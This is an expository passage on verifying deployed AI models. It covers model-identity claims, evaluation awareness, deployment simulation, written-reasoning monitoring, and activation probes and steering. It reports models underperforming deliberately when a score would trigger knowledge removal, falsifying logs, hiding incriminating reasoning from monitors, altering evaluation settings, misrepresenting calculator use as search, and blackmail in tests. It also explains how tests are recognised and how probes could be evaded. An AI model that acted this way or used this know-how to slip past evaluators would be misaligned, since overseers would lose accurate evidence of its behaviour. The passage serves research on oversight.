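Both defences require the weights. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows how to remove backdoors using only inputs and outputs, without detecting them first. The paper's example is a program for addition that gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add 7 and 5 modulo 100, a user picks a random number, say 30, and asks the program for 7 + 30, then for 5 − 30, then for the sum of the two results. The correct answers are 37, 75 and 12. All three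 steps are correct about 61% of the time, so repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common answer almost always gives 12.

The trick works because addition lets the user replace a chosen question with random ones. The paper does something similar for tasks whose correct answers lie close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain simple functions of yes-or-no inputs. Writing open-ended text is not one of these tasks, so the 2022 theorem still limits output tests of a hosted language model.

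### Which system a claim describes

So far the verifier has been testing one fixed system. A provider can also change the system after the test, which raises the identity question. Ristea and Mavroudis split the claim that a system has some property P into two assertions. One is that somebody evaluated a configuration and found that it had P. The other is that people who now use the system under the same name reach that configuration. Either assertion can be true when the other is false. They define the second using three terms:

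- A resolution, r, maps an identifier i, such as a model name, to a configuration, or to nothing if the identifier leads nowhere.
- A reference is stable over a context C if r(i; c) is the same configuration for every observation c in C. The context may be a period of time, a country, a group of users or some combination of these.
- A claim about i is bound in C if the reference is stable there and leads to a configuration. Otherwise the claim is unbound.

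An unbound claim may still be true of the configuration that the auditor tested, but nobody can use the model name to find that configuration again. A name might be stable for an afternoon but not for a month, or for one customer but not across all customers while the provider tries out an update on some of them. Ristea and Mavroudis's survey of OpenAI's system_fingerprint strings gives reason to doubt that even dated model names are stable.

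Claims about an AI system are hard to check when they aren't tied to a specific version of the model. Reports in December 2025 that xAI's chatbot Grok could generate sexualised images of minors led regulators in several jurisdictions to act. Ristea and Mavroudis write that it remains unclear which version produced the images and which one xAI deployed to fix the problem. If a regulator tests Grok now and gets no such images, it cannot tell whether the original reports were wrong or xAI has since fixed the model.

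The word "same" in the definition is vague. If replacing one chip with another counts as a new configuration, hardly any claim about a large hosted service is bound. Ristea and Mavroudis count only material differences, so someone has to decide in advance which changes could affect the property in question.

Outputs alone cannot always show which configuration is running. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) proves that adjusting a model's logits can turn its output probabilities into any others, provided that the model already gives some probability to every output required. For example, suppose a model refuses a request 10% of the time and otherwise complies. If the serving software adds 4.4 to the logit for refusal, the model refuses 90% of the time, and its outputs on that request are indistinguishable from those of a different model that refuses 90% of the time without adjustment.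 A verifier sees only some requests, and the provider can switch off the adjustment at any time without changing the weights.

### Probes that the provider recognises

A provider who knows a verifier's probes can tune a new configuration to pass any fixed set of them. Ristea and Mavroudis note that the provider may learn the probes from public benchmarks or its request logs. The provider could also keep the old configuration running just for the probes. The verifier would then learn nothing about how the service handles other requests, however many times it repeated the probes.

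This works only if the provider recognises the probes and wants to conceal the change. Most changes are routine updates or mistakes, which affect probes and ordinary requests alike. If an update alters the answers to 1% of ordinary requests, 300 unannounced probes that resemble those requests have a 95% chance of including at least one whose answer is altered. A model's answers also vary by chance, so the verifier still needs a statistical test to distinguish a real change from noise.

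The probes must also come from many accounts. Suppose a provider gives an update to 5% of customers. A verifier with one account has a 5% chance of receiving it, however many prompts that account sends. With 60 accounts assigned at random, the chance that at least one receives it is 95%. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore recommend varying locations, accounts and patterns of use. They also recommend publishing some probes, so that anyone can repeat the check, and keeping others private. If only the private probes show a change, the provider has probably adapted to the public set.

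Unannounced probes also make cheating harder, because a provider that cannot tell probes from customers' requests has to serve the tested configuration to nearly everyone or risk exposure. It can still cheat on requests that are very unlikely to be probes, such as those from a large, long-standing client. Passing every probe therefore does not prove that a provider that is trying to hide something serves the tested configuration to every customer.

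### What proof of identity leaves open

The weights determine what a model does with each input, but even a perfect proof that the tested configuration produced every answer would not reveal what the model will do with the next input. The bank could confirm every day that the hash of its loan classifier had not changed, and the classifier would still contain the backdoor.

Harmless-looking changes in what users type can have the same effect, even though the weights stay the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that testing before release cannot anticipate every failure, and cites research in which simply rewording a harmful request, for example by putting it in the past tense, got around safety training.

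Identity matters because test results carry over to a deployed service once a verifier has established that it runs the tested configuration. Suppose 3,000 clean tests put that configuration's failure rate below 0.1%, but 5% of requests may go to an unknown configuration. All of those requests could fail, so the upper bound on the whole service's failure rate is about 5.1%. Proving that the tested configuration handles them too would lower the bound about fiftyfold without any new tests.

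Results also accumulate. A verifier who runs 3,000 tests a month on an unchanged configuration has 30,000 results after ten months, which give a bound of 0.01% if all are clean. If the provider changes the configuration every month, only the latest 3,000 count.

But the results apply to the deployed model only if their assumptions hold. If users begin to ask for things that the tests left out, the old bound no longer applies, even though the configuration is the same. If the model recognised the tests, the bound was never valid, and proving that the deployed configuration matches the tested one does not make it valid.

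Instead of checking the model's identity, a verifier could keep testing the live service with unannounced prompts. This gives direct evidence about whichever configuration is answering, and it can find common failures with few prompts. It is a poor way to look for rare failures, because few verifiers could repeat 3 million tests, or weeks of expert attempts to break the safeguards, after every update the provider may have made.

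## Experiments on whether tested behaviour predicts deployed behaviour

A bound on a model's failure rate in tests holds in real use only if the model responds to tests as it does to other requests. Many models can tell tests from real requests, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Some researchers measure how well models recognise tests and whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Others forecast how often a model will misbehave after release, then count how often it does.

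### Telling a test from real use

In *EvalDetectBench*, a study from the research programme LASR Labs and the UK government's AI Security Institute, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They showed each transcript to a judge model, followed by a question such as whether the conversation came from a test suite or a live service. Each judge answered up to five such questions per transcript, and the transcript's score was the share of "test" answers.

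Each judge's performance is measured by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen test a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The 12 judge models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of three closed model families, the newest model did best: Google's scores rose from 0.76 to 0.87, OpenAI's from 0.78 to 0.83 and Anthropic's from 0.76 to 0.89. Anthropic's lowest-scoring model was Claude Haiku 4.5, which is small, so size may explain part of that rise.

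Li and colleagues also found two biases in earlier measurements. Needham and colleagues (2025) had asked every model the same five questions, chosen for their performance on GPT-4.1. This fixed set understated some models' awareness by up to 0.08 AUROC. The wording of a question can also change the results greatly. On transcripts from two benchmarks, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when asked about the motivation behind the conversation, but did so about nine times in ten when asked about the transcript's origin.

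The other bias came from the transcripts of real use, which researchers usually gather from a mixture of models. When six models judged one another's conversations, every judge rated those written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Which model wrote the replies explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, when it should have explained none. A pool with many Claude conversations would make judges look better at spotting tests than they are. The benchmark selects questions separately for each judge and offers a statistical correction for the mixture of models. The range of 0.76 to 0.89 does not include that correction, so small gaps between companies mean little.

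These scores measure what a model can do when someone asks it directly. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper bound on what it would notice unprompted, provided that it answers honestly. Nobody has tested whether it does. The question may also influence the model's answer by suggesting the idea of a test. AUROC removes this effect only if the question raises the scores of tests and real conversations equally.

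### Recognising a test and acting on it

A model that can recognise a test may still behave the same way during the test as outside it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examined both recognition and behaviour in 37 open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters. Of these, 24 recognised tests better than chance, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people on the same kind of task.

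Some of this apparent awareness was only recognition of formatting, since benchmark questions often look alike, with lettered options or exam-style wording. On prompts whose format no longer revealed their purpose, one Gemma model's score fell from 0.676 to 0.508, almost exactly chance, and the best model scored only 0.622.

Researchers tested whether context changes behaviour by giving one 8-billion-weight model 2,587 pairs of prompts that described the same task as either real or hypothetical. Outright refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7% under the hypothetical wording. Compliance rose only from 11.2% to 11.4%, because nearly all the lost refusals became ambiguous answers, so a verifier who counted only refusals would have overstated the danger.

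A broader experiment tested 35 models on 200 harmful requests, in the original wording and in four reworded versions. Of the 140 comparisons between a model's original and reworded results, 21 showed a statistically significant difference. The largest increase in compliance was 30 percentage points, for one Qwen model given the requests as hypothetical situations. Averaged over all the models, only two rewordings had a noticeable effect. Telling a model that a grader would assess its response lowered compliance from 18.0% to 13.2%, and telling it that the situation was real lowered compliance to 12.2%.

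Both messages made the models more cautious, perhaps because each suggests that the answer has consequences. If models simply behaved better whenever they expected a test, the two messages should have had opposite effects. Still, an auditor who announced the test would have made these models look about five points safer than one who sent the plain request.

Only one of the study's 15 correlations between different measures of awareness was significant, the one between detecting tests and resisting changes of framing. How well a model detects tests therefore reveals little about how it will behave when it detects one. The models were much smaller than leading commercial systems, and being told about a test differs from noticing one, so the effects may not be the same size in larger models or when a model notices a test itself.

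### When models behave worse in tests

Nayan and colleagues describe benchmark results as optimistic, assuming that a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested. But it might also behave worse, for example because it concludes that the scenario is fictional and nobody can be harmed. Or it might recognise a safety test but misjudge which answer the graders want.

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examines "metagaming", the company's term for reasoning about how a scenario is graded, rewarded or monitored, in o3, an earlier OpenAI model. During one stage of training meant to improve o3's abilities, the share of alignment-test samples in which it explicitly mentioned being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The training included no alignment scenarios, so the increase was a side effect.

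In one test, o3 learned that a high score would lead its developers to remove some of its knowledge and not deploy it. Between the end of that training stage and the model's release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of samples, and deliberate underperformance, the misaligned action in this test, rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In another test, which tempted the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%.

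The first result does not prove that suspicion caused the underperformance, since other training took place in the same period. The second does not prove that o3 stopped thinking about graders, because it may only have stopped writing about them, and OpenAI was still trying to distinguish the two. The results do rule out a simple correction in which a verifier subtracts something from every good score, because evaluation awareness can raise or lower a measured failure rate.

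### The assessment that Apollo Research declined to make

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because of this problem. Anthropic's system card for the model, from February 2026, includes a summary that Apollo co-wrote. Apollo received one version of the model on 24 January and another on 26 January. Its preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment, but the model often mentioned that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would take a long time to develop. It asked readers not to count its testing as evidence for or against the model.

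The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 4.6 over three working days and did report results. It found no sabotage of safety research, with the warning that evaluation awareness complicated the finding. The Institute also compared what the model mentioned with what it could recognise:

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being evaluated | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
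| Picked the test out of two conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognised a single test as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Opus 4.6 was the best at recognising tests and the least likely to mention them, so searching its answers for such remarks would have wrongly suggested that awareness was falling. Apollo saw frequent remarks in its own scenarios, so their frequency also depends on the test. Anthropic suppressed internal signals linked to testing, and suppressing one of them moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly cooperation with misuse. Anthropic suggests that the model may behave worse when it believes a situation is real, or that it may use suspicion of a test as one way to recognise misuse, in which case it would be just as suspicious of real attackers.

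Later models have been no easier to evaluate. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models did, and that Claude Mythos 5 had significant awareness of being evaluated, which it did not always put into words. Apollo also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. According to the news site Transformer, Apollo concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, because it recognised tests so often.

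In July 2026, AI agents altered evaluation settings during testing, so test records also need protection from the system being tested. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk due to misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

### Replaying real conversations

The strongest case for behavioural evidence rests on tests that look like real use because they are made of it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that OpenAI published in June 2026 under the name Deployment Simulation. It has five steps:

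1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Let the candidate model, the one awaiting release, write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed before.
4. Use a grader model to count each known kind. Its rate among the replies is the forecast.
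5. After release, run the same graders on real traffic and compare the two rates.

The researchers applied this to four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories, from sexual content to lying about tool use. They fixed the forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the later production rates, although those forecasts included a change they made to the method after the model's release. They analysed the earlier models retrospectively.

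Replaying conversations removed most signs of a test. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, and also searched its written reasoning for remarks about tests and oversight:

| Measure | Real traffic | Replayed conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
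| Reasoning about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

In this comparison, GPT-5.2 continued conversations it had taken part in, which is the easiest case. Li and colleagues found that the original model's style still affected judges' scores after another model had rewritten up to nine of the last messages. A replay that mixes models from different developers may therefore be easier to recognise.

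### Forecasts against later traffic

Williams and colleagues measure a forecast's error as the ratio of the larger rate to the smaller, so a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 replies has an error of 1.5× if the real rate is 15. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5× across the forecasts. Over 60 pairs of category and release, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

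Whether a problem will become more or less common may matter more for a release decision. The simulation predicted this correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual method, which reuses difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, did so in 7.

These figures cover only categories of disallowed content whose real rate changed by at least 1.5×. A developer can't know before a release which categories those will be, so it can't tell which of its forecasts deserve 92% confidence. The sample is also small. If the cases are independent, 12 out of 13 is compatible with a true accuracy from 64% to almost 100%, and seven out of 13 with 25% to 81%. When the researchers included all 20 categories, the simulation got the direction right in 84% of the cases with large changes.

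Assuming that each kind of misbehaviour will stay as common as it was with the previous model requires no simulation, yet this forecast did surprisingly well. In the GPT-5.4 study, the simulation was more accurate than this forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better, so the first preregistered hypothesis failed. The simulation was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5×, and in three of the other nine. Many rates barely changed between models, which favours a forecast of no change. However, such a forecast cannot predict new problems, and finding those is the main reason to test a model before release.

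The simulation's largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, an error of 21×. The simulated environment seems to have contributed more to this error than any change in what users asked. The researchers estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5× with a perfect copy of the production environment. They have since fixed one suspected cause, a difference between the software used for replays and for live traffic.

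The search for unlisted misbehaviour has had one success, calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers established only in hindsight that the automated audit would have found it before release. Because this is a single, fairly common behaviour, it is limited evidence that the audit would catch others.

### Agents and their tools

Replaying a conversation is harder when a model acts as an agent, because its next step depends on files, websites and programs that have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to simulate the tools' responses. They gave this second model the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network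 services.

The method was tested on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A discriminator model saw one real and one simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra resources and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, its rates of misaligned behaviour were also close to those in the real sessions. These results show that the simulation was realistic for a model whose real behaviour was already known. Forecasting a new model's behaviour is harder, because the new model may take actions that the old session gives no guide to.

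OpenAI now uses such results in its case for releasing models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. A monitor that relies on this reasoning might therefore miss more of Astra's misbehaviour, which would make the improvement look larger than it is. In revisions to the card, OpenAI cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

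### Rare failures and missing users

Replaying more conversations can let the method detect rarer failures, but the 3/n bound still applies. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a failure would still happen 5,000 times in a billion messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this in the calculation. This sampling would not reveal a failure that depends on a new ability or tool, since no old conversation would require that ability or tool.

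The ChatGPT sample also excluded business customers, API users, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and anyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. Each replay covers a single reply, so it can miss problems that build up over a conversation, although preliminary trials with several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. OpenAI still uses adversarial testing for rare and severe failures.

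A regulator would have difficulty checking these results, because the developer holds the conversations, runs the graders and reports the later rates. Publishing forecasts before release would at least prevent the developer from adjusting them afterwards. To check the later rates, the regulator would need access to real traffic or an independent source of conversations.

### Public chats in place of private traffic

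Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether conversations from WildChat could predict misbehaviour in private traffic. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose participants received free access to ChatGPT models in return for sharing their chats. The researchers had five OpenAI models write new final replies for about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour in those replies with the rates in private traffic.

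The old WildChat conversations were more useful for predicting deployed behaviour than their age would suggest. For 95% of the forecasts, the real rate was within a factor of about 11 of the predicted rate. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues of three models, the average error was 2.44× with WildChat and 1.75× with recent private conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat identified the better of two models in 63.9% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. In tests using WildChat, GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to its real one, although the original conversations came from much older models.

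Outside auditors usually cannot read a model's full reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misalignment categories rose only from 3.6× to 4.0×, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. The lack of tools in the conversations was a more serious limitation. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting completed work, than for the rest. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, so they contain little of the long, tool-heavy work that agents now do.

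Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four developers. An OpenAI model judged the replies without a fixed list of faults. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that invents scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. This agreement may mean that ordinary chats reveal something about conduct in high-stakes situations, but Sheahan and Carroll point out that common faults, such as overconfidence or poor judgement about refusals, may instead drive both rankings. The judge may also have been biased towards OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3 barely changed the order, but this doesn't rule out such a bias because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

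An auditor can therefore use public chats to find common conversational failures and to compare models roughly. The error figures cover only OpenAI's models, because checking them required OpenAI's private traffic. A provider that wants to deceive the auditor could also recognise the prompts, because they are public.

Other developers have begun to use similar comparisons. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often Beam, the company's open-weight model, mentions being tested during safety evaluations with how often it does so when given a set of WildChat prompts. The rates were similar except in tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. In those tests, a remark about being tested may only show that the model has recognised the attack. Reflection AI acknowledges that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

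To test Beam as an agent outside simulation, the company has worked with the testing firm Andon Labs to put the model in charge of a real vending business in the company's New York office. Beam sets prices, finds suppliers and deals with customers. Spending limits and human approval of bank transfers restrict the damage it can do, so the testers record what it attempts as well as what it achieves. Because the customers and money are real, there are fewer signs that the scenario is artificial, but one small shop shows only a narrow part of how the model would behave elsewhere.

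## Evidence from a model's reasoning and internal activity

Beam's testers can record every price it sets, but the record does not explain why the model chose those prices. Someone with enough access can also examine the reasoning that many models write before they answer and the numbers the network computes to produce each token. Either might show that a model behaved well only because it had recognised a test.

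### Written reasoning

A model's written reasoning, often called a chain of thought, can influence what the model does later because the model reads back what it has written. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers monitor this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. It warns that some misbehaviour will still go unnoticed, and that the method may be fragile because development decisions can make the text less informative. For example, a penalty that Google applied by accident led a model to mention fewer of its shortcuts.

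A model can also solve part of a problem internally without writing that part down. Newer models seem to do this more. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Lindsey also cites the less informative reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

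### Probes and steering

A network's activations are the numbers it computes between its input and its logits. At each layer, a language model has a list of several thousand activations for every token. The layer computes results from this list and adds them to it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream.

A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers, trained to separate two classes:

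s(x) = w · a(x) + b

Here a(x) is the list of activations for prompt x at one layer, w is a list of coefficients of the same length, and b is a constant. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes the usual way to obtain w and b, which is to collect labelled examples and fit a logistic regression. The regression turns each score s into a probability, 1/(1 + exp(−s)), and adjusts w and b, but not the language model, until the probabilities match the labels.

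Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, use a simpler recipe. They take the recipe and its n pairs of prompts from Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*. Each pair describes the same task, once as a real request (x⁺) and once as a test (x⁻). The researchers average the differences in activations:

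v = (1/n) Σ_i (a(x_i⁺) − a(x_i⁻))

Dividing v by its length gives a direction v̂, and the score of a new prompt is a(x) · v̂. A high score means the activations resemble those for real requests.

Suppose a toy network has only two activations, which average (4, 1) on real requests and (1, 5) on tests. The difference is (3, −4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, −0.8). Along this direction, real requests score 1.6 on average and tests score −3.4. A new prompt with activations (2, 4) scores −2.0, which is closer to the tests' average.

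Steering adds a multiple of such a direction to the activations while the model runs:

a′ = a + α m v̂

where m is the average length of the model's activations at that layer and α sets the strength. A positive α pushes the model towards its state for real requests, and a negative α pushes it towards its state for tests. With αm = 3, the prompt in the example moves from (2, 4) to (3.8, 1.6) and its score rises from −2 to 1.

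A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about whether a prompt is a test, but the model may not use that information. Steering tests whether changing the activations changes the model's behaviour. But steering can easily change more than intended, since one direction in the activations may carry several concepts. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that the effect of steering varied greatly between inputs, even among inputs like those used to build the direction.

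### Models with a known answer

To test whether steering recovers a model's true behaviour, researchers need a model whose true behaviour they already know. Hua and colleagues made one by training a language model to write type hints during evaluation but not during deployment. Type hints are optional notes in Python code that state what kind of data a variable holds.

The researchers first trained the model on two sets of documents about itself. One set described the habit with type hints, and the other explained that a certain cue always means a test. They then reinforced type hints in evaluation settings through expert iteration, in which a model produces many answers and trains on those that show the wanted behaviour. The finished model wrote type hints more often in evaluations than in deployment.

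With steering, the model wrote code during evaluation as it would have in deployment. Hua and colleagues built the steering direction from the original model, before this training, so it could not simply have encoded the new habit. This is encouraging because auditors rarely know what a model has learned to do when tested. But the trained behaviour, adding type hints, was harmless, and the researchers chose the cue that signalled an evaluation. A model that learned to recognise evaluations through ordinary training may respond differently.

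Results were less favourable for another model with a built-in signal, described in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), which outputs a marker when it treats a prompt as a test. Adding a line to the system prompt saying that the scenario was not an evaluation reduced the marker's rate to near zero on every dataset. Steering the model's activations worked less well. A line saying that the model was deployed also had a much weaker effect, possibly because a deployed model can still be under evaluation.

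These experiments also help explain why a model's failure to mention being tested is poor evidence that it hasn't noticed. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* separated the direction for recognising a situation from the direction for choosing an action. When researchers steered a specially trained model along one version of the recognition direction, it behaved more as it did in tests, but its remarks about being tested did not increase proportionally.

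### Probes in six models

Heidari and colleagues looked for the same information in six open-weight models that nobody had trained to behave differently in tests. The models came from four families and had 7 to 49 billion weights. The researchers built a direction for every layer from 16 pairs of prompts, then scored 100 real user messages from WildChat and 100 questions from MASK, an honesty benchmark. They repeated this with ten different samples.

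Every model's probe had an AUROC above 0.7 at its best layer, and a check with random directions indicated that this was not a general property of the activations. Other layers did much worse. Some layers in the Olmo models scored below chance, and the probe for Nvidia's Nemotron model, reading the last token of each prompt, worked only in the first few layers. An auditor would therefore need labelled examples from each model to find a layer that works.

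An AUROC of 0.7 is also too low for judging whether a single prompt is a test. If the scores for tests and real messages followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of real messages would catch only about 18% of tests.

The models rarely mentioned being tested. GPT-5.4 graded 3,000 answers from each model on a scale from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (changing strategy because of that awareness), and at least 93.9% of every model's answers received a 0. The probe's score for a prompt also poorly predicted which answers would mention a test. The correlation stayed below 0.19 at every layer of every model, and in four of the six models it was no stronger than the best result from random directions.

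One explanation is that the models notice tests and seldom say so. Another is that the probe partly measures other differences between MASK questions and WildChat messages, such as topic, style and length. Nayan and colleagues found that some apparent awareness disappears when the format doesn't reveal whether a prompt is a test. Heidari and colleagues think such differences are unlikely to dominate their results, because each of the 16 pairs held style and content fixed. The problem may shrink as models grow, since *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that larger models rely less on formatting cues.

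Steering gives some evidence that the direction matters. Heidari and colleagues tried it on four of the models. Pushing activations towards the test side raised the average grade by up to 1.5 points in the smaller Qwen model, 0.7 in the smaller Olmo model and 0.2 in the larger Olmo model. The larger Qwen model responded erratically and returned many empty answers. These grades measure what the models wrote about being tested. The experiment did not test whether the same push made their answers safer or more harmful.

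### Choosing a direction without a known answer

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misbehaviour rate of 0% in Anthropic's alignment tests, but it was also unusually good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with evaluation awareness, the rate rose to roughly 8%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), a post by Google DeepMind researchers, presents this as a case where interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, corrected a flawed evaluation.

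The result is good evidence that the 0% was fragile, but much weaker evidence that the true rate is 8%. Hua and colleagues could compare their steered model with its known behaviour in deployment, but no such record exists for Sonnet 4.5 in situations like those in the tests. The true rate could be higher, because the subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested. It could also be lower, if subtracting the direction also removed some of the model's caution. The 8% was also measured on a model with altered activations, a configuration that nobody deploys.

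Work on other models shows that results can depend heavily on the choice of direction. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* compares nine ways of building one for Kimi-K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Four came from Anthropic's published reports on Claude. Only one of those, based on the contrast between fiction and reality, carried over to Kimi, and it changed harmful behaviour along with awareness. A new direction, built from prompts that nudge the model to consider whether it is being tested, could raise or lower awareness, but harmful behaviour fell at every strength tried. An auditor using the fiction-reality direction could conclude that awareness of being tested affects how much harm Kimi does, while one using the new direction could conclude that harm can fall whether awareness rises or falls.

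Even an irrelevant direction can have a large effect. The UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's approach on another open-weight model, GLM-5, and included control directions built from unrelated contrasts, such as where a book is placed. According to Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary, the controls changed the rate of blackmail as much as the directions meant to suppress evaluation awareness. If so, part of the effect comes from disturbing the network in any direction. An auditor should therefore report results for several directions, with controls of the same strength, and treat the spread between them as uncertainty about the model's real rate.

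### Translating activations into text

Probes and steering require the researcher to decide in advance what to look for. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders avoid this by describing activations in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with two copies of the model under study. The first copy receives a list of activations and writes a short description of them. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activations. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the activations.

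Anthropic used this method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model's activations indicated that it was aware of being evaluated, although it had not said so. In a separate benchmark, auditing agents were better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model with the method than without it.

The descriptions can still mislead, because training rewards reconstruction and does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with independent methods. A verifier who finds a worrying description would need to do the same before treating it as proof.

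### How far developers rely on internal readings

Probes use little enough compute to run on live traffic, because the network has already computed the activations and the probe adds only one weighted sum. They are the first layer of the internal monitoring system described in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also used probes as a first filter, with a language model examining whatever the probe flags. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* notes that these two systems look for misuse by customers, in areas such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Monitoring a misaligned model is a further difficulty, because reinforcement learning might teach it to evade the probe.

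Lindsey says Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand networks completely to research likely to help safety work within about 18 months. This includes investigating incidents in which Claude misbehaved, where the conclusion often depends on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Because models may leave more of their thinking unwritten, Lindsey considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations.

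Evidence from outside Anthropic supports the concern. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that its tests of unreleased models suggest several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Some are weakening faster than AISI's researchers expected, according to the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). Overseers may therefore come to depend more on internal readings before those readings are good enough to replace written reasoning.

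### Readings from the model in service

An API returns text and no activations, so an outside overseer cannot use it to inspect the deployed model's internal activity. If a provider gives a regulator a copy of the weights, the regulator can run probes on its own machines and learn a good deal about that copy. However, the results will not describe the deployed model if the provider serves customers a different checkpoint.

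The provider could instead send probe scores from the live service, but a dishonest provider could compute those scores with the tested model while another model writes the answers. The regulator would need some way to check that the activations behind a score also produced the answer, such as the activation fingerprints used to check a provider's work on a trusted machine.

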